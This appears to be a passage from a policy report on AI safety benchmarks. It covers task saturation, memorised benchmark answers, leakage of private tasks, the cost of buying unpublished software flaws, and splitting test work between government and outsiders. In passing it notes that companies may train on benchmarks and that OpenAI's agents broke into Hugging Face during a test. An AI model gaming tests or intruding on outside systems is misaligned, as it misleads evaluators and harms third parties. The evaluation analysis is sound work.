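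Testers learn little about the difference between models from tasks that are too easy. In the formula CAISI used for DeepSeek V4 Pro, if one model solves a task half the time, a model one unit better solves it 73% of the time. If the task is four units easier, the two models solve it 98.2% and 99.3% of the time. A tester would need far more tasks to detect a gap that small.

RAND, an American research organisation, applied the same kind of analysis to tests of dual-use biology. In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that many tasks no longer provide useful information about new models. But some hard tasks still do, and recent models have improved most on difficult tasks that may be relevant to real-world risks. An overall average can hide this progress because scores on the easy tasks hardly change. Testers could drop the easy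 tasks and keep the hard ones, which would take less work than building a new benchmark.

### When models have seen the questions

A high score may also come from memory. A model that could solve 60% of a benchmark's tasks without memorisation will score about 68% if it has memorised the answers to a fifth of them, because it gets full marks on that fifth and 60% on the rest. MedChemBench takes its material from published papers and patents, and OpenAI could not rule out that some of it was in the models' training data.

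Amin Karbasi, Cisco's chief AI scientist, told Axios that if every model scores 95%, companies may be training on the benchmark. They may also have built better models, and no one can tell which is true from the score alone.

Publishing only half of a benchmark helps separate the two explanations. Scale AI did this with FORTRESS, an earlier benchmark of safeguards, by making 500 of its roughly 1,010 prompts public. If a model does much better on the public half than on the private half, and the halves are equally hard, it has probably learned some of the public prompts. AILuminate's practice and official prompts allow the same comparison.

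Private tasks can leak too. To test a closed model, a tester usually has to send the tasks to the developer's computers, where the developer could record them. A contract can forbid recording, but the tester may have no way to check whether the developer complies. The risk grows with every new model release, because the tester sends the same tasks to the same companies again.

### What a hard new task costs

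Replacing an old benchmark gets more expensive as models improve, because only very skilled people can write tasks that are still difficult. For hacking benchmarks, testers may also have to buy the software flaws that the tasks are built on. Chris Canal of EquiStamp told Axios that his company had been asked for a harder version of a popular benchmark, built on serious, unpublished flaws. One such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and the other bidders include the Russian and North Korean governments.

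A benchmark with 40 of these flaws, as many tasks as the older Cybench has, would cost $2 million to $4 million before anyone wrote test code, or 20% to 40% of what Congress gives CAISI in a year. The flaws would also lose much of their value as test material once the software makers published fixes, because later models could be trained on descriptions of them. But a tester who kept a flaw secret would leave the software's users exposed to attack.

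One AI company suggested to Canal that its model could look for new flaws on the open internet instead. This would be cheaper, but it would put outsiders at risk, as OpenAI's July test did when its agents broke into Hugging Face. Models could search copies of software inside a closed network for flaws, and people would then have to confirm the models' findings.

### What a benchmark can take over

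Benchmarks built outside government work best for tests that many people need to repeat and that require no secret information. They can compare the safeguards of released products, track progress in general chemistry or biology knowledge, and check open-weight models.

In the earlier example of 600 test campaigns a year, outsiders could run the 400 that test released models in their public version or in that version with tools for working independently. If one of the five developers published its models' parameters, outsiders could also run its 40 campaigns with the safeguards off. That would leave the institute with 160 campaigns a year, with three to six running at a time if all were light. AISI could then assign at least 16 of its roughly 100 technical staff to each, enough to add some of the slower red teaming and uplift studies.

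This is the most favourable case, because it assumes that outsiders have the money and developers allow the testing. Even then, their results would come after release, and a closed model's refusals could hide part of its ability. For an early warning, someone still has to test the model before release with its safeguards off. Third-party evaluators can sometimes do this if the developer agrees. An institute could also run DualChem on an unreleased model, which would save time in a four-day test, but Scale would have to share the questions.

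Tests that depend on classified information will stay with governments. Scale's chemists can judge whether a model gives correct advice about laboratory work, but judging whether that advice would remove a real obstacle to making a chemical weapon may require classified information about how past programmes succeeded or failed. Scale acknowledges that outside evaluators cannot replace this government expertise, and a benchmark that included such information could not be public.
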